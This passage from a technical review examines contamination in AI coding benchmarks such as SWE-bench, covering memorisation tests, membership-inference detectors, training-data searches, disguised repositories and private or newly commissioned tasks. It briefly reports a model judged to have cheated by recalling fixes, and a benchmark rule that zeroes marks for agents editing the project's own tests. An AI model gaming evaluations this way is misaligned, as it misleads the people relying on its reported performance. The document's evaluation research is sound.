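| SWE-bench Verified | 76 | 73 | 70 | 66 |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69 | 71 | 63 | 65 |
| Newer issues, same projects | 59 | 56 | 50 | 47 |
| pandas and PyTorch | 52 | 53 | 46 | 44 |

(For the newer issues, the paper's text gives a range of 50 to 68 per cent across the ten models, but its chart shows 43 to 59. The table follows the chart.)

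The main comparison is between 76 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and at most 53 per cent on the outside projects. These figures come from different models, but the gap is about as large when each model is compared with itself, at 24 points for o3 and 20 for Opus 4.

### Do hints in the issue explain the gap?

Users often paste error messages into an issue, and these can include the path of the faulty file. The researchers found the path in 27 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified issues, compared with 16.5 per cent of those from pandas and PyTorch. Leaving out such issues lowered the scores, but the gap stayed at 24 points for o3 and rose to 22 for Opus 4, so explicit paths don't explain it.

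An issue can also hint at the file without giving its path. One of the correct answers in the study was `sklearn/linear_model/ridge.py`, which anyone who knows scikit-learn could guess from a complaint about ridge regression. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, ran a comparison that deals with hints of this kind. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for all the files that needed changing, once with only the issue and once with a list of every file path in the project as well. They used SWE-bench Verified, two monthly sets from SWE-rebench, and 500 issues from five popular projects in BeetleBox, a collection of bug reports. These are the percentages for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

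| Tasks | Issue only: all files found | Issue only: at least one found | With file list: all found | With file list: at least one found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65 | 73 | 76 | 84 |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17 | 35 | 43 | 87 |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12 | 34 | 28 | 74 |
| BeetleBox | 12 | 43 | 21 | 69 |

With the file list, the model found at least one correct file in 87 per cent of the January tasks and 84 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. Without the list, the figures were 35 and 73 per cent. If the January issues had been vaguer, the model would have scored lower on them with the list too, so its main difficulty with these tasks was that it did not know the file paths. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern.

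Prathifkumar and colleagues also report that the models were six times better on SWE-bench Verified at finding edited files without extra context. That figure depends on counting an answer as correct only if it includes every edited file, which is harder when a fix changes several. When one correct file is enough, the models do 1.7 times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on BeetleBox.

The researchers regard the task as logically impossible with so little information, so they conclude that the benchmark was probably in the models' training data. But a model could also name the right file if its training data included only the project's layout. The January tasks come from a wider range of projects, whose layouts may not have been in the training data.

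The newer issues in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* are better evidence of memory for individual tasks, because familiarity with the projects should help with old and new issues alike. Even when the issue gave no file path, o3's score fell from 70 per cent on the old issues to 50 per cent on the new ones, well beyond the margin of error of about 8 points. The score may also have fallen because the newer bugs are in more obscure files, or because the projects have moved some files since the model's training. Neither study repeated the comparison with a file list, which would show whether the newer issues are simply harder.

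The comparison with pandas and PyTorch has a similar weakness. The researchers chose the earliest issues available, so a model that knew only the projects' current layouts could name a file that did not exist at the time of the issue.

### Rewriting deleted functions

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* also tests for verbatim recall. The researchers deleted the functions that the reference fix changes, gave eight models the issue and the rest of the file, and asked them to write the missing functions. They then measured how many of the five-token sequences in each answer also appeared in the corrected functions.

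Opus 4 had the highest overlap, at 35.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, 28.9 on the other SWE-bench tasks, 18.3 on the newer issues and 17.7 on pandas and PyTorch. The researchers conclude that the models had memorised the benchmark's solutions.

However, the overlap with the faulty versions of the same SWE-bench Verified functions was 28.8 per cent. A fix usually changes only a few lines, so most of the overlap comes from code that was already in the project, and only the difference between the two figures concerns the fix. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4's answers were 6.2 points closer to the corrected version than to the faulty one, while on the newer issues they were 2.0 points closer to the faulty one. We would expect this pattern if the training data contained the corrected code only for the older tasks. But a model that works out a fix will also write something closer to the corrected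 version, so Opus 4 may instead have solved more of the older tasks.

The two tests in the study sometimes give different results. OpenAI's o3-mini named the right file in 68 per cent of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but only 3.6 per cent of its sequences matched the corrected functions.

### Similarity to the reference fix

Testers can also compare complete solutions with the reference. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, did this for 70 refactoring tasks, which ask an agent to reorganise code without changing what it does. Their reference solutions come from public pull requests. For each agent solution that passed, they compared the set of lines it added, A, with the set that the reference added, B, using the Jaccard similarity:

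J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity, J, is the number of lines found in both sets divided by the number found in either. The average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. The researchers conclude that the agents shared a third to a half of their lines with the reference, but that estimate is too low. If two solutions each add 100 lines and have 67 in common, J is 67/133, or about 0.50. An average of 0.51 therefore corresponds to about two-thirds of the lines, and 0.35 to about half.

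Much of this overlap could arise without recall. Refactoring often moves existing code, so two programmers who move the same function will add the same lines. The instructions also specified the interface of the new code in 64 per cent of the tasks. When agents wrote new tests for a project instead, the average similarity to the reference was only 0.08 to 0.11.

Low similarity doesn't rule out recall either. Raghavendra and colleagues expected memorised solutions to cluster near 1.0, but they published only averages, which can hide such a cluster. If a fifth of the solutions were exact copies and the rest had a similarity of 0.39, the average would still be 0.51. A model may also remember the approach, the right file or a single name such as `edit_only`, and write everything else itself. The researchers accept that their check can't prove there was no contamination. The check also has little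 bearing on SWE-bench Verified, where the fixes are about a thirtieth as long.

### The same answer in separate sessions

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, compared a model's answers with each other as well as with the reference. The assumption is that a memorised fix comes out the same every time, while reasoning produces different solutions. Song gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine SWE-bench Verified tasks, five times each, in separate sessions that contained only the issue text. Each task then received a contamination score:

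score = 0.5g + 0.3(1 − d) + 0.2(1 − s),

where g is the average similarity of the five answers to the reference fix, d is their diversity (0 if they are identical) and s is the standard deviation of their similarity to the reference. Song treated scores of 0.6 or more as signs of contamination.

Two Django tasks scored 1.00 and 0.96. They appear to be the two username tasks that OpenAI had used as examples of memorisation. For each, the model gave five identical answers that closely matched the reference, without any analysis first. It answered in about 5 seconds, compared with 17 to 21 seconds for the six tasks that Song classed as reasoning. In separate runs, all ten changes for the two Django tasks fitted the project's code and passed the tests.

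Recall would produce this result, but an easy task can too. One of the fixes is the short one that Gemini recited in OpenAI's probing, and competent programmers would probably write much the same thing. The answer may also be in the issue, and a model that copies a suggested fix will repeat itself too. Song cites an earlier audit in which about a third of passing fixes had their solution in the issue or its comments.

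The settings also made identical answers more likely. Song set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, to zero. The model then always takes the most probable token, and its answers differ only because of tiny numerical variations in the hardware. These variations have more chances to change a long answer. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing, an answer of 154 tokens (the average for one of the Django tasks) would stay the same 86 per cent of the time, and one of 1,200 tokens only 30 per cent.

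The control tasks don't resolve this, because Song chose tasks that agents solved less than half the time. In the runs with tests, Opus 4.6 solved none of the three. The experiment therefore compares easy tasks with hard ones. Better controls would be equally easy tasks published after the model's release. If the model's answers to those varied, identical answers to the older tasks would be stronger evidence of recall.

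Song reports a perfect separation between contaminated and uncontaminated tasks (p ≈ 0.012), but used the model's behaviour in the experiment to assign tasks to the two groups. In the original groups, one of the three suspected tasks scored 0.51, lower than a control task at 0.53. The formula also gives any set of identical answers at least 0.5, however little they resemble the reference. An Astropy task scored 0.64 although its answers had a similarity of only 0.28 to the reference. Song suggests that the model had memorised a different solution, but it could equally have made the same wrong guess five times.

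### How developers screen for memorised tasks

To allow for easy tasks, the AI auditor in Anthropic's screening of Claude Mythos Preview discounts any overlap that a competent programmer would produce. A separate rule flags comments that match the reference word for word. That rule is sensible because two programmers who independently write the same line of code are unlikely to explain it in the same words.

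According to a summary on the hugobowne site, Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead over the earlier models on three versions of SWE-bench, at every threshold for removing tasks. Anthropic found most of the questions and answers from CharXiv Reasoning, a test about scientific charts, in its training data, so it wrote 100 altered questions. All the models did slightly better on these, and Anthropic kept the test. It could not easily write equivalent questions for MMMU-Pro, which asks questions about images, and left those results out.

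Raghavendra and colleagues report that Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe a similar screen of SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual, and that the company left flagged tasks out of its headline scores. Such a screen misses some recall, and it can also make scores too low by removing easy tasks whose solutions naturally resemble the reference.

Outside testers also run such screens. The security company Endor Labs judged that Claude Fable 5 had cheated on 38 of 200 tasks in its test of secure programming, almost always by recalling the project's own fix from training data. The company says no instruction in the prompt can prevent this recall. The figure depends on distinguishing a recalled fix from a similar one that the model worked out itself.

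### Estimating exposure from token probabilities

Membership inference tries to determine whether a given text was in a model's training data, usually from the probabilities that the model assigns to the text's tokens. The simplest version looks for low perplexity. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a refinement called Min-K%. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few tokens that surprise the model, while a text from its training data contains fewer. Their method therefore considers only the least probable tokens:

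Min-K%(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where the sum covers the k per cent of tokens in text x with the lowest probabilities, and E is the number of those tokens. A score closer to zero suggests that the text was in the training data. The researchers found that k = 20 worked best.

Suppose a line of code has ten tokens. Eight are easy to predict, and the other two form the name of a new parameter. With k = 20, only those two count. If a model gives them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.10, the score is (−4.61 − 2.30)/2 = −3.45. If another model gives them 0.40 and 0.50, the score is (−0.92 − 0.69)/2 = −0.80. With a threshold of −2, the tester would conclude that only the second model was trained on the line. But the name might just have been easy for that model to predict. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% tends to mistake unseen text made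 of common words for training data, and code is full of common words and conventional names.

The usual measure of such a detector is its AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen training text higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.0. Min-K% averaged 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for perplexity.

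### Testing a whole dataset

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* describes a detector called CoDeC that tests a collection of texts instead of a single one. It has four steps:

1. Measure the average log probability that the model assigns to the tokens of one item from the collection.
2. Put another item from the same collection in front of it and measure again.
3. Subtract the first result from the second to get the change, Δ.
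4. Repeat this for all N items and calculate the share for which Δ is negative.

In symbols, the score is (1/N) × Σ 1[Δ(xᵢ) < 0], where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. If the extra item makes the model less confident about 450 of 500 tasks, the score is 90 per cent.

The researchers reason that an example from an unfamiliar collection improves the model's predictions by indicating what kind of text will follow. If the model was trained on the collection, the example adds little and may disrupt what the model has memorised. About 100 items are enough for a stable score. The researchers treat scores above 80 per cent as a warning, and recommend comparing several models on the same collection because very varied texts can also produce high scores.

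CoDeC separated training collections from unseen ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.9 per cent. The unseen collections had all appeared after the models' training cut-offs, so this result may partly reflect the collections' dates rather than whether the models had trained on them. A second experiment avoids this problem because it scored the same collection before and after training. When the researchers fine-tuned models on a collection, its score rose above 90 per cent.

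But fine-tuning a model on some questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, also gave a high score to MMLU questions the model had not seen. A high score can therefore mean that a model has learned the style of a test rather than its answers. For SWE-bench, training on other issues from the same projects might have a similar effect.

A low score doesn't prove that a test is clean either. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) applied CoDeC to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and to its own version, which kept the wording of each problem but changed the answers by redefining addition and the other operations. The score for Falcon3-3B, a small open model, fell from 78.1 per cent on the original problems to 0.0 on the altered ones, and the other four models also scored 0.0 on the altered problems. The wording of the problems may well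 have been in the models' training data, but every altered item also included the new definitions, and giving the model an example probably made those definitions much easier to predict.

### When a detector only detects the date

To test Min-K%, Shi, Ajith and colleagues built WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia pages about events. The 394 training texts came from pages created before 2017 and the 394 unseen texts from pages created after the start of 2023. Models trained between those dates cannot have seen the later pages, but the two groups also describe different years, so a detector could do well by recognising the period.

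*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) compares published detectors with classifiers that don't use the model at all. On WikiMIA, the best published detector identified 43.2 per cent of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the unseen ones. At the same error rate, a classifier using only dates in the text identified 52.3 per cent, and one based on which words appeared identified 94.7 per cent. Simple classifiers of this kind beat the best published results on all eight datasets examined.

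Narrowing the gap between dates does not fully solve the problem. In one dataset of scientific papers from February and March 2023, the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain the term "GPT-4" or a label from a conference whose deadline was in March. Both the classifier and the best detector found few of the training texts in this dataset, with the classifier only slightly ahead at 2.7 per cent to 2.5 per cent.

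These results show that the tests were poor, but they don't show that the detectors had picked up only dates. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) provides more direct evidence of that. It compared Wikipedia text held back from a model's training data with Wikipedia text from after 2023. The model had seen neither, yet Min-K% and similar methods told them apart. Shi, Ajith and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. Min-K% worked almost as well after ChatGPT had reworded the Wikipedia texts, although the reworded versions could not have been in the training data.

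The same problem would affect a test on new software. Suppose a tester applies Min-K% to PyTorch issues from before and after a model's cut-off. The newer issues mention new functions and version numbers, to which the model assigns low probability, so the detector correctly labels them as unseen. But an older issue that was never in the training data would contain familiar names, and the detector could label it as seen. The tester would therefore learn little from good results on the newer issues about whether the model had trained on the older ones. The tester could check for this problem by trying to separate the two groups with a program that uses only their words. If that program did as well as Min-K%, the tester would have no reason to think Min-K% was detecting exposure.

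A sounder test randomly divides texts from the same source and period into a training group and an unseen group, as *SoK* (2024) recommends. Researchers have been slow to adopt this method. *Gap-K%* (2026) still uses WikiMIA as one of its two tests, and *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) warns that a newer version, WikiMIA-24, probably has the same fault because it changes only the dates.

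Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, built a fairer test around OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. They matched the seen and unseen texts for word use and, where possible, for date and quality. A classifier that looked only at words then did no better than chance at telling the two sets apart. Of the 18 detectors they tried, the best reached an average AUC of 0.68, and Min-K% reached 0.66. The average for all the detectors they compared was 0.56 on Python code and 0.59 on Java. With an AUC of 0.59, a detector shown one training file and one unseen file would identify the training file 59 per cent of the time, which is too unreliable for judging a single reference fix.

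Removing the matching changed some detectors' AUC by as much as 0.42. It raised some results and lowered others, so a tester can't correct for a difference in date or style by subtracting a fixed amount.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons for such weak results. Model developers train on so much text, often only once, that a single document leaves little trace. Unseen documents also share many phrases with the training data. This overlap seems particularly relevant to code, since a project's next release repeats most of the previous one.

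Cheng and colleagues' perplexity method, Min-K% and CoDeC all need token probabilities, so outsiders can generally use them only on open models. The N-gram coverage method needs only a model's output, but it raises the same questions about dates.

### Searching the training data

If the training data are public, a tester can search them for the benchmark instead of inferring what they contain. Shi, Xiang and colleagues did this to make sure that their unseen texts really were unseen. They split each text into all its sequences of 13 consecutive tokens and used an index of the full training data to calculate

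overlap = sequences found in the training data / all sequences in the text.

They rejected any text with an overlap of 20 per cent or more. The remaining unseen texts overlapped by about 5 per cent on average, and the code by about 9 per cent, so even a text that is new to the model usually contains some familiar sequences. Licence notices and standard opening lines, for example, appear in thousands of projects.

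Prathifkumar and colleagues cite *LessLeak-Bench*, which searched StarCoder's training data for duplicates of test tasks and had experts check the matches. It found duplicates of 10.6 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 8.7 per cent of those in the full SWE-bench.

Such figures are likely to be too low, because searches for exact sequences miss rewritten text. For example, a fix of 60 tokens contains 48 sequences of 13 tokens. If someone publishes a copy with different variable names at the 13th, 26th, 39th and 52nd tokens, every sequence contains a changed token and the overlap falls from 100 per cent to zero, although 56 of the 60 tokens are the same and the code does the same thing. A blog post that explains the fix in plain English would not match either. This is why the filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed so few of the alternative versions of MBPP problems.

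Even an exact match shows only exposure. For closed models, only the developer can run the search, as Anthropic did for CharXiv Reasoning.

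## Do models still succeed on disguised or unpublished software?

Testers who can't search a model's training data can try to make memorised answers useless. They can disguise a public project so that its names and layout no longer match what the model learned, or set tasks whose solutions nobody has published. Models do worse on disguised projects, but the reasons are hard to separate. The best current models can still complete large changes that have never been public, though usually not perfectly.

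### Disguising a public project

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, describe a program called SchrodingerRepo. It makes four kinds of change to a SWE-bench Verified task without altering what the software does:

1. Rewording: one language model rewrites the issue, and another checks that no necessary information has been lost.
2. Renaming: the project's own files, classes and functions get new names. For example, `QuerySet` can become `LedgerSuite`, and "Ledger" can then replace "Query" in other names too. Names that belong to Python or to other libraries stay the same.
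3. Reordering: functions and classes swap places within a file, wherever the order makes no difference.
4. Rewriting: an agent writes the code around the bug in a different form that behaves identically, bug included.

A software layer between the agent and the project handles the renaming. It shows the agent only the new names and translates the agent's commands back before running them. Reordering and rewriting change the actual files, but only those that the reference fix touches, because altering whole projects would take too many resources. The researchers ran the project's tests on each reordered or rewritten version and kept it only if the bug was still there and everything else still worked.

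Before the main experiment, the researchers tested the models for recall. They gave each model a task's identification number and a small part of the issue, then more of the issue in each round. Human experts checked the replies for details of the solution that were not in the prompt. For every model, they found such details in more than 65 per cent of tasks, and parts of the actual fix or tests in more than 18 per cent. The larger figure includes replies that only identified the right file or function, so the smaller one is better evidence of recall.

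The agents then attempted the original and disguised tasks. The table gives pass@1 in per cent, with the disguised scores averaged over three disguises of each task.

| Model | Original | Reworded | Renamed | Reordered | Rewritten | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 43.0 | 43.4 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 |
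| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7 | – | – | – | – | 42.3 |

The full disguise lowered scores by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Gemini's score fell the most, but its result covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall, so it isn't comparable with the others. Renaming had the largest effect. Renaming alone lowered DeepSeek's score as much as the full disguise did, and it lowered GPT-5.1's by 7.4 points, compared with 8.4 for the full disguise. Rewording the issue made little or no difference.

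The agents also needed more actions per task. GPT-5.4-mini's average rose from 11 to 20, and DeepSeek's from 46 to 100. For both models, over 80 per cent of the extra actions were for exploring the project by moving through folders, searching, reading files and running small experiments.

One Django task took an agent 37 actions in the original project and 217 in the disguised one, although it submitted the same fix both times. The issue was about methods with names like `get_FOO_display`. In the original, the agent searched for that pattern in the folder `django/db/models` and found the faulty code almost at once. In the disguised version, the folder was `storage_engine/object_models` and the methods had names like `render_FOO_label`, so the agent had to look through much of the project before finding the code.

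### Does the disguise make any project harder?

Chen and colleagues conclude that strong scores on SWE-bench depend partly on familiar names and layouts. This conclusion holds only if the disguise lowers scores less on unfamiliar projects. As a control, they ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026, all newer than the model. It scored 17.27 per cent both with and without the disguise.

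Each of those scores corresponds to 19 solved tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise lowered the model's score of 46.8 by 11.2 points, or 24 per cent of its successes. The same proportional loss on the newer tasks would be four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. If ten tasks switched between solved and unsolved for unrelated reasons, the margin of error on the difference would be about six tasks. The control is therefore consistent both with the disguise doing no harm on the newer tasks and with it causing the same proportional loss as on the older ones.

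The amount of work the model did is better evidence for the researchers' view. On the newer tasks, the disguise increased GPT-5.4-mini's actions by 8 per cent and the text it had to read by 22 per cent. On SWE-bench Verified, the figures were 76 and 255 per cent. If the new names made all code equally hard to navigate, the increases should have been more alike. Chen and colleagues also report that, among the newer tasks, the disguise added more work in old and widely used projects. The disguise therefore seems to remove an advantage that agents have only on familiar projects. But the model failed more than 80 per cent of the newer tasks even without the disguise, and it may have gone wrong on many of them before the names could make much difference.

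Knowing a project well is also different from remembering a particular fix. The researchers' recall test could help separate the two. If memories of individual fixes caused the falls, scores should have fallen more on tasks where the model had recalled part of the fix than on other tasks from the same project. The published scores aren't broken down this way.

### Do new names remove memory or meaning?

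A good name tells readers what code does even if they have never seen the code before. A programmer who had never used Django would probably find `QuerySet` easier to understand than `LedgerSuite`, because "query" suggests a request to a database and "ledger" suggests a book of accounts. Part of the fall in scores may therefore come from worse names.

A second experiment in the same study supports this possibility. It applied the disguise to 144 questions about how three other public projects work. GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.4 to 65.7 out of 100, and renaming alone lowered it to 66.4. DeepSeek's score fell by only about half a point. The questions do not ask for a fix, so memorised fixes cannot explain GPT-5.4-mini's drop. Either the disguise made the projects less recognisable to the model, or the new names were less informative.

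Testers could choose new names that are as clear as the old ones, such as `LookupResults` for `QuerySet`. If scores fell just as far, the drop would be unlikely to come from the names losing their meaning. Testers could also ask programmers who don't know the project to work on both versions, and measure how much the disguise slows them down.

Success on a disguised task does not rule out recall. A model may recognise Django from its structure and its calls to other libraries. The renaming also covers only names already in the project, so a model that remembers a parameter the fix introduces, such as Django's `edit_only`, can probably still use it.

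### Answering questions without the code

Withholding the project altogether gives another estimate of what a model already knows about it. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Code-QA-Bench*, did this for ten of the 12 projects in SWE-bench. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 explored each project's code, wrote an answer about how part of it works, and only then wrote the question. Four models answered the questions under three conditions:

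- closed-book: the question alone
- code-only: the question and the project, without its comments or documentation
- documented: the question and the complete project

GPT-5.4 gave each answer up to 5 marks each for accuracy, completeness and specificity. The score is the total divided by 15. These are the averages for the four models:

| Questions | Closed-book | Code-only | Documented |
|---|---|---|---|
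| 528 answerable from the code | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.864 |
| 100 that need the documentation | 0.629 | 0.860 | 0.931 |

The study's headline figure for the benefit of seeing the code, 0.23, comes from the smaller set of questions. On the larger set, the benefit was 0.36.

The models could have worked out part of a closed-book answer from the question and from how similar software usually works, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that they remembered half the answers. Answers also earn specificity marks for naming files and functions. On the questions that need documentation, DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 3.5 out of 5 for specificity without seeing the project, but only 2.4 for accuracy. Asking the same kind of questions about projects newer than the models would show how much of a closed-book score is possible without remembering the project.

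Subtracting the closed-book score from the code-only score does not isolate inference, because a model reading the code may work out something it could also have remembered. On the larger set, the four models' closed-book scores ranged from 0.442 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 0.560 for Opus 4.6, but those two models both scored 0.89 when given the code. Opus 4.6 had no visible advantage with the code, despite knowing more beforehand and having written the reference answers.

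Removing the comments and documentation made almost no difference on the larger set, partly because the researchers had already removed anything from the reference answers that the code alone could not support. The code also kept its original names, and a name like `validate_email_format` already describes what the function does. Zhang, Qu and colleagues suggest replacing names with meaningless labels to measure how much models depend on them, but leave that for later work. That test would have the same difficulty as SchrodingerRepo, because meaningless labels remove both the names a model might remember and the information those names give about the code.

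### Private libraries and invented changes

Renaming is an old way to disguise software. *When Language Model Meets Private Library* (Zan, Chen and colleagues, 2022) took 101 programming problems about pandas and converted them to use an imaginary library called Monkey. The `dataframe`, pandas' basic table, became a `knowledgeframe`, and the function `isin` became `iscontain`. OpenAI's Codex, an early coding model with 12 billion parameters, had a pass@1 of 18.88 per cent on the pandas problems and 1.47 per cent on the Monkey versions.

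The fall in Codex's performance mainly shows the effect of missing information, rather than a loss of memorised answers, because Codex had no way to find out that the function it needed was now called `iscontain`. Agents working on a project disguised by SchrodingerRepo can at least read the code.

Zan and colleagues also wrote 50 problems about TorchData, a real library released after the training data for another model, CodeGen, was collected. The smallest CodeGen model solved 6.7 per cent of them using only what it had learned in training, and 9.8 per cent when the prompt included the names, signatures and short descriptions of the right functions. It was too weak at programming for this information to help much. These scores are now out of date, but the two kinds of test still have different uses. Monkey has the same structure as pandas, so it tests whether a model can apply what it knows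 under new names. A new library may also require the model to learn an unfamiliar design.

*CodeUpdateArena* (2024) invents changes to real functions and pairs each change with programming problems that require the updated function. A later study that uses the test, *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026), gives the example of a sorting function that gains the argument `reverse=True`. Since the change never happened, a model could not have learned it from real code or manuals.

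The test is mainly meant to compare ways of updating what a model knows. One of the two simple methods the researchers tried worked much better than describing the change in the prompt. The later study, which used a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, also checked whether the model could still solve unrelated problems after the update.

*CodeUpdateArena* acknowledges that it was very difficult to invent changes that were both creative and realistic. An obvious change is easy to guess. For example, Python's own `sorted` function already has a `reverse` argument, so a model might try it on another sorting function without having read about the update. A stranger change is harder to guess but less like one a developer would make.

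Real updates also affect existing projects, often in several places, and agents in the upgrade tasks described earlier often changed only some of those places. A short problem about one altered function does not test for this. The researchers also had trouble writing tests for machine-learning functions and for anything that needs an elaborate set-up, such as a web server. Real APIs change often in these areas. The invented changes have been public since 2024, so current models may have trained on them, and testers who want to use this method now need to invent new ones.

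### Private code from companies

The public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are only part of the benchmark. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, collected 1,865 tasks in three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Projects | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | anyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | the researchers only |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases bought from start-ups | the researchers only, with scores published |

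Only the commercial set uses code that was never public. The held-out set's task descriptions and choice of projects are secret, but the projects are open source, so the original fixes may be on the public web. The researchers chose projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to release its code on the same terms. They expected this to discourage companies from using the code in training, but a legal deterrent doesn't show that the code is absent from the training data.

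In September 2025, the best score on the commercial set was 17.8 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.1. Published scores on both sets are available for two models. GPT-5 scored 15.7 per cent on the commercial tasks and 41.8 per cent on the public ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 9.1 and 42.7 per cent. These gaps do not by themselves show that most of the models' success on public code came from recall.

However, the public and commercial runs may not be comparable. According to OpenAI's audit, the best early score on the public tasks was 23.3 per cent, little more than half what these models later scored. The researchers probably reran the public tasks under different settings and kept the older commercial results. The early public score is 5.5 points above the commercial score of 17.8 per cent, a gap about equal to the margin of error. The tasks may also differ in difficulty, and Deng and colleagues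 attribute the lower commercial scores to the difficulty of navigating company code. All of these scores are now out of date, since the best public score passed 80 per cent in 2026.

### New changes to public projects

A tester can also commission changes that nobody has made before. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected 100 such tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*. They work for Toptal, which supplies freelance engineers, and 17 engineers from its network wrote the final tasks. Each engineer chose a project they knew well, described a change that a real team might want, and wrote their own solution. They could not use bugs that someone had already fixed in public.

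The tasks cover 87 open-source projects and 11 programming languages. Most start from code dated August or September 2026. The typical request is about 150 words, and the typical solution changes 471 lines. The agents work offline and cannot read the project's later history.

This benchmark gives partial credit, whereas many only record whether a solution passes. Each task's author divides the mark among several criteria, mostly automatic checks of what the software does. Some criteria are "blockers", and failing one limits the total mark. For example, a solution that earns 0.8 but fails a blocker with a limit of 0.6 scores 0.6. Fourteen tasks also have conditions that reduce the mark to zero, such as the agent editing the project's own tests.

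Before using a task, the team checked that the author's solution scored exactly 1 and that the unchanged project scored 0. For 35 tasks, they also checked that the grader accepted a different valid solution. This should catch some overly narrow tests, which were common in SWE-bench Verified.

Seven models attempted each task five times in October 2026:

| Model | Average score (%) | Attempts with full marks (%) |
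|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 | 26.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 23.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0 | 3.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5 | 3.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2 | 1.0 |

These results are good evidence that leading models can do substantial programming work without recalling the solution. The changes had no published answer, yet the best two models earned about two-thirds of the available marks and completed roughly a quarter of their attempts perfectly.

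The scores can't be used to estimate how much recall adds on older tests. Opus 5.5's 67.3 per cent is far below the best scores on SWE-bench Verified, but the code changes here are many times larger and are marked differently. The researchers also selected the final tasks because current models found them difficult, which lowers scores whether or not a model relies on memory.

Part of the ranking may depend on how the researchers handled unfinished attempts. They discarded and reran any attempt that reached the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Opus 5.5. Counting those 27 as zeros would lower Opus 5.5's average to about 64 per cent, roughly the same as GPT-6 Astra's.

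Another benchmark of original tasks, DeepSWE, gives quite different results. According to Vrdoljak and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the two leaders on DeepSWE all score between 71.4 and 72.3 per cent. The same models range from 32.5 to 67.3 per cent on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Both benchmarks use changes that no project had adopted, so the choice of tasks and the method of marking can affect scores a great deal even when the solutions are new.

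The paper's title refers to "unfamiliar codebases", but according to its limitations section, the projects are public and their code is probably in the models' training data. The benchmark therefore rules out recall of a published solution but not the advantage of knowing the project, while private company code rules out both.

### Secrecy and outside checking

A secret test stays useful for longer, but outsiders have to trust that its tasks are fair. OpenAI and others could find the faults in SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks because they could read them. The held-out and commercial tasks went through similar preparation and may have similar faults, but outsiders can't check how many. As a compromise, ExpertCrowd-SWE publishes 24 of its 100 tasks with their graders and keeps the other 76 private. The published tasks let outsiders judge the team's methods, but not the quality of any hidden task.

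A test is also not fully secret when the model runs on its developer's servers, because the agent has to send the request and parts of the code there. The reference solution can stay private, but the developer receives the task and the model's attempts. The developer's policies and any agreement with the tester determine whether that material is used in training.

If a later model improves much more on a benchmark's public tasks than on its private ones, exposure is a likely reason. Deng and colleagues intend their held-out set for this check. The comparison needs many tasks. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, with 24 public and 76 private tasks, the margin of error on the difference between the two sets would be about 11 points for a model like Opus 5.5. On SWE-Bench Pro, with 731 public and 858 held-out tasks, it would be about 5 points for a model that solves half of them. Following the same models over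 time would make the check more precise and would also account for one set being harder from the start.

### A model trained on text from before 1931

The opposite approach is to keep an ordinary programming test and use a model that can't have seen any software. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained a language model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. Digital computers did not exist then, and Python appeared sixty years later.

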